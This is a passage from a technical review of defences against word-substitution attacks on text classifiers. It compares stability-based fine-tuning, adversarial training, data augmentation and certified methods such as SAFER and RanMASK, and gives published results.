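A weak attack can make a low λ look sufficient. Someone who used only the Carlini–Wagner or L-BFGS attack would choose a λ of 1, but those attacks rarely succeeded in this test, so their ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. PGD shows that the classifier with a λ of 1 has a robust accuracy of at most 48.9%.

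Text attacks differ in strength too. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that TextFooler usually lowered accuracy more than A2T, which uses gradients to choose its substitutions. It is safer to run several attacks and count a validation text as correct only if none of them succeeds. Keeping another attack for the final test then shows whether the chosen weight works beyond the attacks used to select it.

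### Training on unlabelled text

The stability term compares two predictions, so training can compute it on unlabelled text. This matters because robustness may require much more data than ordinary accuracy. Carmon and colleagues study a simple model in which the inputs form two bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy, robustness to perturbations of size ε requires about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. When ε is 0.25 and d is one million times n₀, this factor is about 60, ignoring constants. They prove that all the additional examples can be unlabelled.

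Their practical method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a second network on all the data with the TRADES loss. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, this gave 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack and 89.7% on clean images, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the original TRADES classifier. Self-training without the stability term gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The improvement in robustness would not have shown up under the Carlini–Wagner attack, where TRADES scored 65.0% and robust self-training 64.9%.

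True labels added little to accuracy under attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding another 531,000 images raised this to 86.0% without labels and 86.4% with them. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a network with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gained 21.7 points of robust accuracy from unlabelled data, over 95% of what it would have gained from as many extra labelled images.

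A stability term alone uses the data less effectively. When Carmon and colleagues dropped the guessed labels and applied only a consistency penalty to the unlabelled images, as in virtual adversarial training, accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower than with robust self-training. One likely reason is that, without guessed labels, the network can behave like classifier C on those images. Miyato and colleagues suspected a similar problem on Rotten Tomatoes.

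*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of the TRADES loss that avoids this. On unlabelled inputs, it compares the model's prediction on the perturbed text with the prediction of a fixed, ordinarily trained classifier. If that classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.95, C's stability term becomes 0.83 instead of 0, so the loss no longer rewards C for being undecided.

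In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) reworded unlabelled reviews by translating them from English into French and back. They added the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on the original and reworded reviews to the clean loss, with a weight of 1 in most experiments. The prediction on the original was held constant. With only 20 labelled IMDB reviews, this cut the clean error of the smaller BERT from 18.4% to 5.5%. The error of a larger BERT with further pre-training on IMDB text fell from 6.5% to 4.2%, slightly below the 4.5% that a large BERT without that pre-training achieved with 25,000 labelled reviews.

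Xie and colleagues explain this by treating texts as points and drawing a line between any two that rewording can connect. One label can then spread to every text in a connected group. If P_i is the share of texts in group i, the chance that m random labels leave a new text's group unlabelled is

Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m

With 20 labels, the chance that a given group has none is about one in a million if there are two equal groups, but 82% if there are a hundred. Varied rewording that merges small groups can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed. This argument assumes that rewording never changes the true class. Chains of synonyms can break that assumption, as happened when Jia and colleagues grouped words and a chain linked "good" to "bad".

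These text results concern only clean accuracy. Back-translation produces natural paraphrases but doesn't search for ones that fool the classifier, so a classifier with a 4.2% error rate could still fail against TextFooler.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the trade-off is unavoidable. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between strips of width ε, which is also the largest allowed perturbation. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but a perturbation can flip its prediction on every input. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without perturbations, so its robust error is only 50%. The trade-off arises because the perturbations change the true class. The equivalent in text would be a substitution set that includes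 antonyms, and the obvious remedy is a better list of synonyms.

A second kind of example doesn't depend on such mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes data in which many weak clues together give high clean accuracy, but every robust classifier has to ignore them. Suppose each of d features averages +η for one class and −η for the other, and has a variance of 1. Averaging all the features gives the right class 99% of the time if η√d is at least 2.33. With 10,000 features, an η of 0.023 is enough. But an attacker who can shift every feature by a little over 0.046 can move the average to the wrong side of zero. If the only other clue is right 90% of the time and the attacker can't change it, a robust classifier can reach only 90% accuracy.

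Synonyms could be weak clues of this kind. If reviewers who write "film" are slightly more favourable than those who write "movie", a classifier that ignores the swap misses a hint that an ordinary classifier can use. Some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable, but the theory doesn't show how large it is for real reviews.

The loss is very common in image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower, depending on the benchmark, and only two beat their counterparts, each by 0.4 points. However, researchers built these classifiers mainly to score well under attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose under a milder setting.

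Part of the loss comes from having too little data, since Carmon and colleagues improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs by adding unlabelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) likewise explains that robust self-training helps because the robust classifier is trained to match an accurate ordinary one on many more inputs.

Fine-tuning is another possible cause, because it can overwrite useful features from pre-training. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked image classifiers through ordinary fine-tuning. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10% by the end, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, kept most pre-trained weights frozen. One image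 model with only 3.6% of its weights trained did better under four attacks than a model with all its weights trained. Both findings suggest that changing fewer pre-trained features can help, though neither concerns text.

### RIFT and forgotten features

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial fine-tuning makes a language model forget more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because perturbed inputs are unlike the pre-training text and the training takes longer. In its experiments on IMDB, the distance between BERT's weights and their pre-trained values kept growing during training, and was larger at the end when the stability weight was higher.

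Their method, RIFT (robust informative fine-tuning), adds a third term to the loss:

total loss = clean loss + λ · KL(p ‖ q) + α · matching loss

The perturbations come from the convex hull, as in ASCC-defense. The matching loss uses a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. For a batch of texts from the same class, the model under training processes the perturbed versions and the frozen copy processes the clean ones. The loss for text i is

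−ln [exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)]

apart from a constant, where s_ij measures how similar the first model's features for text i are to the frozen copy's features for text j. The loss is low when a perturbed text's features identify the text it came from. With 32 texts, random guessing gives ln 32, or about 3.5. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features, which measures how much one set reveals about the other.

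The matching loss pushes the features of different texts apart. Across the whole dataset, this would conflict with the need to group texts by class, so comparing texts only within each class avoids the conflict. For BERT on IMDB, accuracy under the Genetic attack was 77.2% with matching within each class and 76.1% with matching across all texts.

Dong and colleagues used a λ of 10 on IMDB and 5 on SNLI, with an α of 0.1 and 0.7. Their results, in per cent, use ASCC-defense as the version without the matching loss:

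| Model and dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: ASCC | Clean: RIFT | Genetic: ordinary | Genetic: ASCC | Genetic: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 38.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9 | 80.1 | 84.2 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 82.6 | 83.5 |

RIFT improved both accuracies in all four cases, which supports the idea that forgetting does some harm. But the first row probably overstates the gain in clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of 74.6% for ASCC-defense is lower than its accuracy under attack, which is impossible on the same texts. Elsewhere the paper gives 78.1% for BERT with an α of zero, which should be the same method. With that figure, RIFT adds only 0.2 points to clean accuracy.

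RIFT left most of the lost accuracy unrecovered. RoBERTa lost 14.8 points on IMDB with ASCC-defense and regained 4.1 with RIFT. On SNLI, BERT regained 1.1 of 9.8 points and RoBERTa 0.8 of 4.2. RIFT may not prevent all forgetting, so forgetting could account for more of the loss than RIFT recovered. Tripling α to 0.3 didn't help BERT on IMDB, though, as its clean accuracy stayed at 78.3% and its accuracy under the Genetic attack fell to 76.2%.

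A simpler remedy, penalising the distance from the pre-trained weights, lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 74.8% to 73.9% but raised it under PWWS from 68.3% to 69.1%. The differences are small, but they show that the choice of attack can also change the ranking of methods on text.

The choice of λ probably accounts for some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues chose λ and when to stop training for the best accuracy under attack, without setting a minimum for clean accuracy. A defender who accepts less protection could probably keep more clean accuracy by choosing a smaller λ.

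## Comparison with adversarial training and data augmentation

Stability-based fine-tuning is one of three common ways to train a classifier on altered text. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training texts and gives each copy the label of its original. Adversarial training also keeps the original label, but searches for alterations that raise the loss. All three usually include the clean loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the clean probability of the true class. They differ in what they add to it:

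| Method | Added term | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | −ln q_y | Random |
| Adversarial training | −ln q_y | Worst case found by a search |
| Stability-based fine-tuning | λ · KL(p ‖ q) | Random or worst case |

Data augmentation and adversarial training both use the true label as the target, but they choose the altered text differently. Stability-based fine-tuning can use the same altered text as adversarial training and differ from it only in the target. Few experiments isolate the effect of the stability term, which requires changing the target while keeping the alterations the same.

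### How the two targets differ

With p held constant, the negative gradient of the stability term with respect to the altered text's logits is p − q. For the true-label loss, it is y − q, where y is (1, 0) if the first class is correct. For the true class's logit, the two differ by 1 − p_y, so they are nearly equal when the clean prediction is confident and correct. The table shows four invented cases, with the true class first. A plus sign means that training raises the true class's logit.

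| Clean → altered | True-label loss | Forward KL | Push from true label | Push from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.511 | 0.459 | +0.40 | +0.39 |
| (0.90, 0.10) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.511 | 0.226 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| (0.30, 0.70) → (0.25, 0.75) | 1.386 | 0.006 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| (0.30, 0.70) → (0.60, 0.40) | 0.511 | 0.184 | +0.40 | −0.30 |

When the classifier gives a positive review the probabilities (0.30, 0.70), and a swap changes them to (0.25, 0.75), the prediction is wrong both times but fairly stable. The forward KL is 0.006, while the true-label loss on the altered review is 1.386. In stability-based fine-tuning, the clean loss still moves the original review's prediction towards the right answer, with a push of 0.70, and the altered review's prediction can follow. But if a swap corrects the mistake, as in the last row, the stability term pulls the altered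 review's prediction back towards the wrong answer.

The true label is therefore the better target while the classifier still gets many training texts wrong, but the clean prediction is better when the label is wrong. Suppose a favourable review is mislabelled as negative, and the classifier gives it (0.90, 0.10) and a reworded copy (0.85, 0.15), with the positive class first. The true-label loss on the copy is 1.90 and pushes the positive logit down by 0.85, and the clean loss also pushes in this wrong direction. The stability term pushes the logit up by 0.05. A clean prediction can also reflect that a review is mixed, which a single label can't, and it is available for unlabelled text.

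Neither target helps if a swap reverses the meaning of a text, since both then ask for the old answer.

Using both terms amounts to training on a softened label. If the terms have equal weights and p is held constant, their combined gradient is twice that of a cross-entropy loss whose target is the average of the label and the clean prediction. In the running example, this target is (0.95, 0.05). For the review at (0.30, 0.70), it is (0.65, 0.35), which still favours the correct class.

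### Small changes and the search for them

The two losses also respond differently to small changes in the logits. With two classes, if a perturbation narrows the gap between the logits by a small amount d, the true-label loss rises by about (1 − p₁)d, where p₁ is the clean probability of the true class. The KL, as before, is about ½ p₁(1 − p₁)d².

With p₁ = 0.90 and d = 0.2, the true-label loss rises by about 0.02, while the KL is about 0.002. When the classifier is confidently wrong, with p₁ = 0.05, the coefficient of d in the loss is 0.95, but that of d² in the KL is only 0.02. The stability term therefore hardly penalises a steep slope around a badly misclassified text.

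*R-AT* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2022) derives a general version of the formula for the true-label loss. For a perturbation of length ε along the gradient, the adversarial loss is approximately the clean loss plus ε times the length of the loss gradient at the clean text. Adversarial training therefore acts as a penalty on the length of that gradient.

Using the true-label loss also makes the search easier. Its gradient is normally not zero at the clean text, so the search can start there, and it moves towards a wrong answer. In virtual adversarial training, which searches for the largest KL divergence, the gradient is zero at the clean text and the search may not move towards a wrong answer.

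### A direct comparison on images

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared all three methods on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They first trained ResNet18, a standard image network, for 30 passes through the unaltered images. Every other network started from those weights and trained for ten more passes with augmentation, adversarial training or a stability term. The study used six kinds of alteration: random noise, JPEG compression, resizing, adversarial noise, rotation and off-centre cropping.

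With random noise, the best augmented network beat stability training only at the noise level that Laermann and colleagues had used to pick the best network, and it did worse at other levels. Some settings also made augmented networks much worse on unaltered images. The results of stability training varied less, even though its runs covered 12 combinations of settings and the augmentation runs covered 8. More combinations would normally produce a wider spread, so this is good evidence that stability training was easier to tune.

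Stability training processes two versions of each image per step, which could give it an advantage. Laermann and colleagues therefore also ran augmentation for 20 passes instead of ten, but its best result barely improved.

They then tested networks on alterations not used in training. After training on resized images, even the best augmented network did nearly 10% worse on JPEG images than the network with no extra training. Stability training neither helped nor hurt in this test. Stability training with random noise gave its best results on all the noise-like alterations, including compression and resizing, whereas augmentation always worked best on the alteration it had trained on. Neither method's benefits carried over from noise-like alterations to rotation or cropping.

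The adversarial noise came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Stability training improved accuracy at every attack strength. Adversarial training helped little or not at all against weak attacks but did better than stability training against medium ones. Both methods used FGSM images, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the training target. However, FGSM is a weak, single-step attack, and Laermann and colleagues warn against treating FGSM results as a measure of general robustness.

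Augmentation with FGSM images was no better than no extra training. But augmentation that alters half of the images minimizes, on average, the same loss as the adversarial training in this experiment, which weighted clean and altered images equally. Such a large difference in results between nearly identical objectives suggests that details of the set-up, such as how many images each step processed, affected the results.

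Laermann and colleagues used the forward KL for most alterations but got better results on rotated images with the symmetrised KL. They argue that the forward KL suits alterations that distort an original, whereas a rotated photograph is as valid as an upright one. Synonyms resemble rotations, since neither "film" nor "movie" is a distortion of the other. But the worst network trained with the symmetrised KL did worse than the starting network on unaltered images, which is consistent with that distance tending to pull down predictions on clean inputs.

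### Defences for text under the same rules

Papers on text defences are hard to compare because each uses its own attack rules. Li and colleagues benchmarked ten existing defences and one of their own under the same rules, all on BERT. The attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review. The altered text also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. Total queries to the classifier could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

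The table gives results for six training methods, in per cent. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' name for FreeLB without a limit on the radius.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Added attack texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
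| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| ASCC-defense | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |

"Added attack texts" means augmentation with texts that an attack has already produced. This method had the advantage of training on examples of the attack used in testing, and on AG News it beat ordinary FreeLB under TextFooler. On IMDB, FreeLB did better under both attacks. A likely reason is that the IMDB reviews, which average 208 words compared with 44 for the news articles, allow far more combinations of word swaps.

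FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy of these six in every column except AG News under BERT-Attack, where ordinary FreeLB and augmentation were slightly better. It was also more accurate on clean text than ordinary training on both datasets, so true-label adversarial training doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy, at least with perturbations of this kind.

ASCC-defense, the only method in the table known to use a KL stability term, did much worse than FreeLB++. The gap can't be attributed to the KL term, because ASCC-defense also searched a different region and used a synonym list that only partly matched the attacker's. For words in both lists, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

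### Adversarial training with real words

PGD and FreeLB perturb word vectors. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, instead trained on actual word substitutions with a method called A2T (Attacking to Training). Searching for substitutions is slow, which makes them hard to use in training. TextFooler ranks words by running the classifier once per word, so a long review needs hundreds of runs. A2T estimates the importance of all the words at once from the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It also uses a smaller network to check that the meaning stays similar. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

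Yoo and Qi trained each classifier for one pass on clean text and three passes with added adversarial texts. Before each of those three passes, they generated new adversarial texts for about 20% of the training set. They weighted the true-label losses on clean and adversarial texts equally. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a similar number of texts from two ordinary augmentation methods, back-translation and SSMBA. SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps. The table shows how often the A2T attack succeeded against BERT, so lower is better. Yelp is a collection of business reviews.

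| Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |

The methods in the table use about the same target and number of added texts, so their results differ mainly because of which texts the classifier saw. Adding adversarial texts was far more effective than adding natural variations. But the table favours A2T, because A2T was trained and tested with the same attack. Under TextFooler, A2T lowered the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, and the rate rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp.

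The quality of the substitutes affected clean accuracy. A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. With these, BERT's clean accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. When BERT generated the substitutes instead, clean accuracy fell on all four, including from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi explain that a language model can produce words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some of the added texts probably had the wrong label. A stability term would have had the same problem with these texts.

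Adversarial training can also produce stability without a loss term for it. Yoo and Qi measured the distance between BERT's final vectors for original and adversarial texts, using six attacks on each dataset. Training with A2T reduced the average distance in every case. A classifier that learns to be confident and correct on both versions of a text must make similar predictions for them, but two similar predictions can both be wrong.

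### Adding a divergence penalty to adversarial training

R-AT (regularised adversarial training) perturbs the word vectors with one gradient step and runs the perturbed text through the network twice with different dropout. Its total loss is the clean loss, plus the average true-label loss of the two passes, plus a weighted KL in both directions between their predictions. This KL compares two predictions for the same perturbed text, so it would be zero if the two passes agreed, even if both disagreed with the clean prediction. R-AT therefore does not test whether a stability term, which compares clean and perturbed predictions, adds anything to adversarial training.

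Ni and colleagues trained three kinds of network with and without the KL penalty, five times each. On IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Averaged over four datasets, it added 1.35 points for a BiLSTM but only 0.3 and 0.6 for the other two networks. More than half of the BiLSTM's gain came from one dataset of long Chinese texts, where accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.4%.

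These accuracies are all on unperturbed inputs. The experiment isolates the KL penalty well and shows that consistency under dropout can improve ordinary accuracy, but it does not show whether agreement between clean and perturbed predictions helps against word substitutions. The closest text experiment on that question is by Liu and colleagues, who studied misspellings and found that a stability term on word vectors brought no further gain once training included labelled misspellings.

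### Matching features or word importance

Several defences compare a network's internal values instead of its predictions. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) introduces feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), which learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and multiplies each word's vector by its score. Training uses the true-label loss on clean and adversarial texts and penalises the difference between the scores of a word and its substitute. This encourages a classifier that relies on "fantastic" to give similar importance to "marvelous". When TextFooler attacked BERT on IMDB, the model's accuracy was 3.8% after ordinary training, 23.3% after adversarial training and 28.4% with FLAT.

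Chen and Ji tested the penalty separately for an LSTM on SST. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 10.0%. The penalty helped only when combined with another term, which stops the network from giving nearly every word a score close to 1. Without that term, accuracy was 8.2% with the penalty and 8.4% without it, because there were hardly any differences in importance left to penalise. Plain adversarial training reached 12.4%, 4 points more than FLAT without either term, although the two methods should be almost the same. This gap makes the smaller gains in the paper uncertain.

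In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) matched the vectors of whole texts before fine-tuning, without using labels. Their contrastive loss pulls a text and an adversarially reworded copy together and pushes other texts away. The push prevents the network from giving every text the same vector, which would minimize a simple distance penalty. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT and the average distance between the vectors of original and adversarial texts.

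| Training | AG News, attack success | IMDB, attack success | AG News, distance | IMDB, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6% | 99.0% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Contrastive, then ordinary | 80.7% | 87.8% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 75.3% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Contrastive, then adversarial | 23.5% | 74.4% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Adversarial training with true labels brought the vectors closer together than the contrastive loss did, even though it has no term for their distance. It also gave far more protection, and adding contrastive training to it gained only 1 or 2 points. Contrastive training was at a disadvantage because it stopped before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning could undo some of its effect, whereas a stability term stays active throughout fine-tuning. Contrastive training on unlabelled text from another subject also helped, but less. Training on Wikipedia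 texts lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB only to 95.7%.

SemRoDe (semantic robust defence) compares the features of a group of clean texts with those of a group of adversarial texts. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests several distances between the two groups, and also the true-label loss, using adversarial texts from TextFooler in every case. This experiment comes close to changing only the target, although the distances are between features rather than predictions. The results below are for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

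| Term added to the clean loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% |
| True-label loss | 86.8% | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| L2 distance | 85.4% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 21.0% | 27.0% |
| Optimal transport | 85.6% | 28.6% | 37.4% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% |

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and penalising it made BERT less robust than no defence. CORAL compares how the features vary together, and optimal transport measures how far one group of features has to move to match the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two groups after a transformation that also reveals other differences between them. Penalising this discrepancy gave more than twice the accuracy under TextFooler that the true-label loss did, and training took about the same time.

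A matching term can thus work better than the true label on the same kind of adversarial text, but the result depends heavily on the choice of distance. It also doesn't carry over directly to a KL divergence between predictions. Formento and colleagues decided against KL for features because they would have had to estimate probability densities in 768 dimensions from small batches. A stability term avoids this problem because predictions are already probabilities. Their method also ignores classes when it matches the groups, so it could in principle align adversarial texts of one class with clean texts of another.

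### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on synonym attacks has mostly compared complete methods. Bouri and Saoud and *S-GBT* both report comparisons with ASCC-defense. These don't isolate the effect of the stability term, because Bouri and Saoud's method drops both the perturbed texts and the KL term, and *S-GBT* takes a similar approach.

*Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) introduces fast adversarial training (FAT), which keeps the true label and changes how training finds the perturbations. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, perturbations from a single gradient step had the same sign as those from a longer search in over 90% of entries. Perturbations of the same text in successive epochs had the same sign in 77% to 97% of entries. FAT therefore takes one step per text, starting in the direction of the previous epoch's perturbation.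 This needs two backward passes per text, compared with six for a five-step search, so FAT can train for 30 epochs in the time the longer search takes for ten.

FAT was the most robust of the defences the paper compared, none of which needs a list of synonyms. Because FAT uses the true label, this result is evidence about the search and the length of training rather than the target. The same shortcut might work for a stability term, since the search for the largest KL already needs a starting direction.

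Training on an attack doesn't always make a model robust to it. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a 2025 competition on detecting machine-written text, teams could use the attack code to generate training data. Many attacks became easy to resist, but the score under synonym substitution was only 61.3%. The organisers suggest that the altered texts are so unlike ordinary machine-written text that a detector has to learn them separately. Word choice is probably part of the evidence in this task, and substitutions can remove it, so a stability term would train the detector to give the same answer with less evidence.

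## Randomised smoothing and certified guarantees

None of the training methods compared so far guarantees that an attack will fail. A stability term is an average over the perturbations used in training, so a low value does not rule out errors on others. Suppose 10,000 random rewordings of a review all keep the right label. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all its rewordings change the label. But the median IMDB review has 10³¹ rewordings, so up to 3 × 10²⁷ of them could still change it. Searching finds such rewordings more often than random sampling does, but the largest KL divergence it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate needs an upper bound that holds for every allowed rewording.

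Researchers get certified guarantees against word substitutions either by taking a vote of the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, or by calculating how far the network's output can change over all the substitutes at once.

### Two meanings of smoothing

A stability term makes a single network locally smooth. At prediction time, the network still processes each text once, and nobody checks how smooth the network is around that text.

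Randomised smoothing makes a prediction by altering the text at random many times, labelling each altered copy with an ordinary network (the base classifier), and returning the most common label. A small change to the text only slightly changes the share of copies given each label, even if the base classifier's own predictions change abruptly, because two similar texts produce many of the same altered copies.

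The certificate therefore applies only to the vote, so a base classifier trained this way has no guarantee when used on its own.

### How SAFER certifies a vote

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, alters texts by replacing words with synonyms. It distinguishes the substitution set, from which the attacker chooses, from a larger pool, from which the classifier draws its own random replacements. The method has five steps:

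1. Each word's substitution set contains the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its own.
2. Each word's pool contains the words that chains of synonyms connect to it. If there are more than 100, the pool keeps the 100 most similar.
3. To classify a text, the program replaces every word with a random draw from its pool, in which all words are equally likely.
4. The base classifier labels the result. The program repeats this many times and counts the votes.
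5. The program calculates how far an attacker could shift the vote shares, and issues a certificate if the winner would still win.

The fifth step depends on how much the pools overlap. Suppose the pools of "film" and "movie" each have 100 words and share 98 of them. Whichever word the text contains, a random draw lands on one of the shared words 98% of the time, and all shared words are equally likely in both cases. The attacker's swap can therefore affect only the other 2% of draws. If q_i is the smallest overlap between the pool of word i and the pool of any of its substitutes, then all the swaps together can shift the vote share of any class by at most

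1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

where L is the number of words in the text. The certificate holds if the true class leads the runner-up by more than twice this amount, since the attacker could lower one share and raise the other.

With ten words that each have an overlap of 0.98, the largest possible shift is 0.18, so in a two-class task the true class needs a vote share above 0.68. With 35 such words, the shift exceeds 0.5 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Long reviews can still get certificates because many words add nothing to the shift. If a chain-connected group has 100 words or fewer, all its members have the same pool, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

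This resembles giving all connected synonyms the same vector, which failed because chains of synonyms linked "good" to "bad". SAFER largely avoids this problem by limiting large groups to the nearest 100 words, but this reduces the overlap to below 1.

The size of the pool is thus a compromise. Ye and colleagues varied it for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Largest pool size | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
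|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the vote | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Small pools overlap too little to certify many reviews. Very large pools overlap almost completely, but the random replacements garble the text so badly that the base classifier misclassifies many reviews.

At the best size, the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 81.2%, slightly above the 79.7% and 78.7% of two methods that use interval bounds, explained below. The advantage was larger on Amazon reviews, 24.9% against 14.0% and 12.4%, though all three figures are low. SAFER needs only the base classifier's answers, so it also works with networks that read characters or word fragments. A character-level network reached 82.0% on IMDB, and BERT reached 87.35%. For BERT, Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer, on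 randomly reworded reviews with their true labels.

The bound provably cannot be improved without knowing more about the base classifier than its vote shares, because for any given shares, an attack can achieve the full shift against some classifier.

The certificate applies only to swaps from SAFER's own table. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) reports that a BERT classifier with SAFER had 23.8% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 5.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. TextFooler uses its own list of substitutes, so this result doesn't contradict the certificate, but it does show that the certificate is of little use against an attacker with a different thesaurus.

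### Certifying a vote over masked copies

Masking removes the need for a thesaurus. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2021) introduced RanMASK, which makes copies of the input text and hides a random selection of words in each. A base classifier labels the copies, and RanMASK combines the predictions. BERT suits this well because it was pre-trained to guess hidden words. If most words are hidden and the attacker has changed only a few, most copies contain none of the changed words and are identical to masked copies of the clean text.

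Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker changes d. The share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Votes can differ only on those copies, so this is also the largest possible shift in any class's vote share.

With 20 words of which 4 remain visible, one changed word appears in 4 out of 20 copies on average, so the shift is at most 0.20. For two changed words, it is 1 − 3,060/4,845, or 0.37. Suppose the true class in a two-class task has a vote share of 0.75. After one change it still has at least 0.55 and wins. After two changes it could fall to 0.38, so the certificate covers one change but not two. (An attack with two changes may not exist. The bound just can't rule it out.)

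The table shows the vote share that the true class must exceed, for two levels of masking:

| Words changed | Largest shift, 4 of 20 kept | Share needed | Largest shift, 2 of 20 kept | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.51 | impossible | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.72 | impossible | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Hiding more words extends the certificate, but the base classifier then has to judge a 20-word text from two words.

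The program also has to estimate the vote share from a sample, so the certificate must use the lower confidence limit. If 75 of 100 copies get the right label, the true share is above about 0.67 with 95% confidence, which is too low to certify even one word change when four words are visible. If 750 of 1,000 do, the lower limit rises to about 0.73, which is high enough to certify one change.

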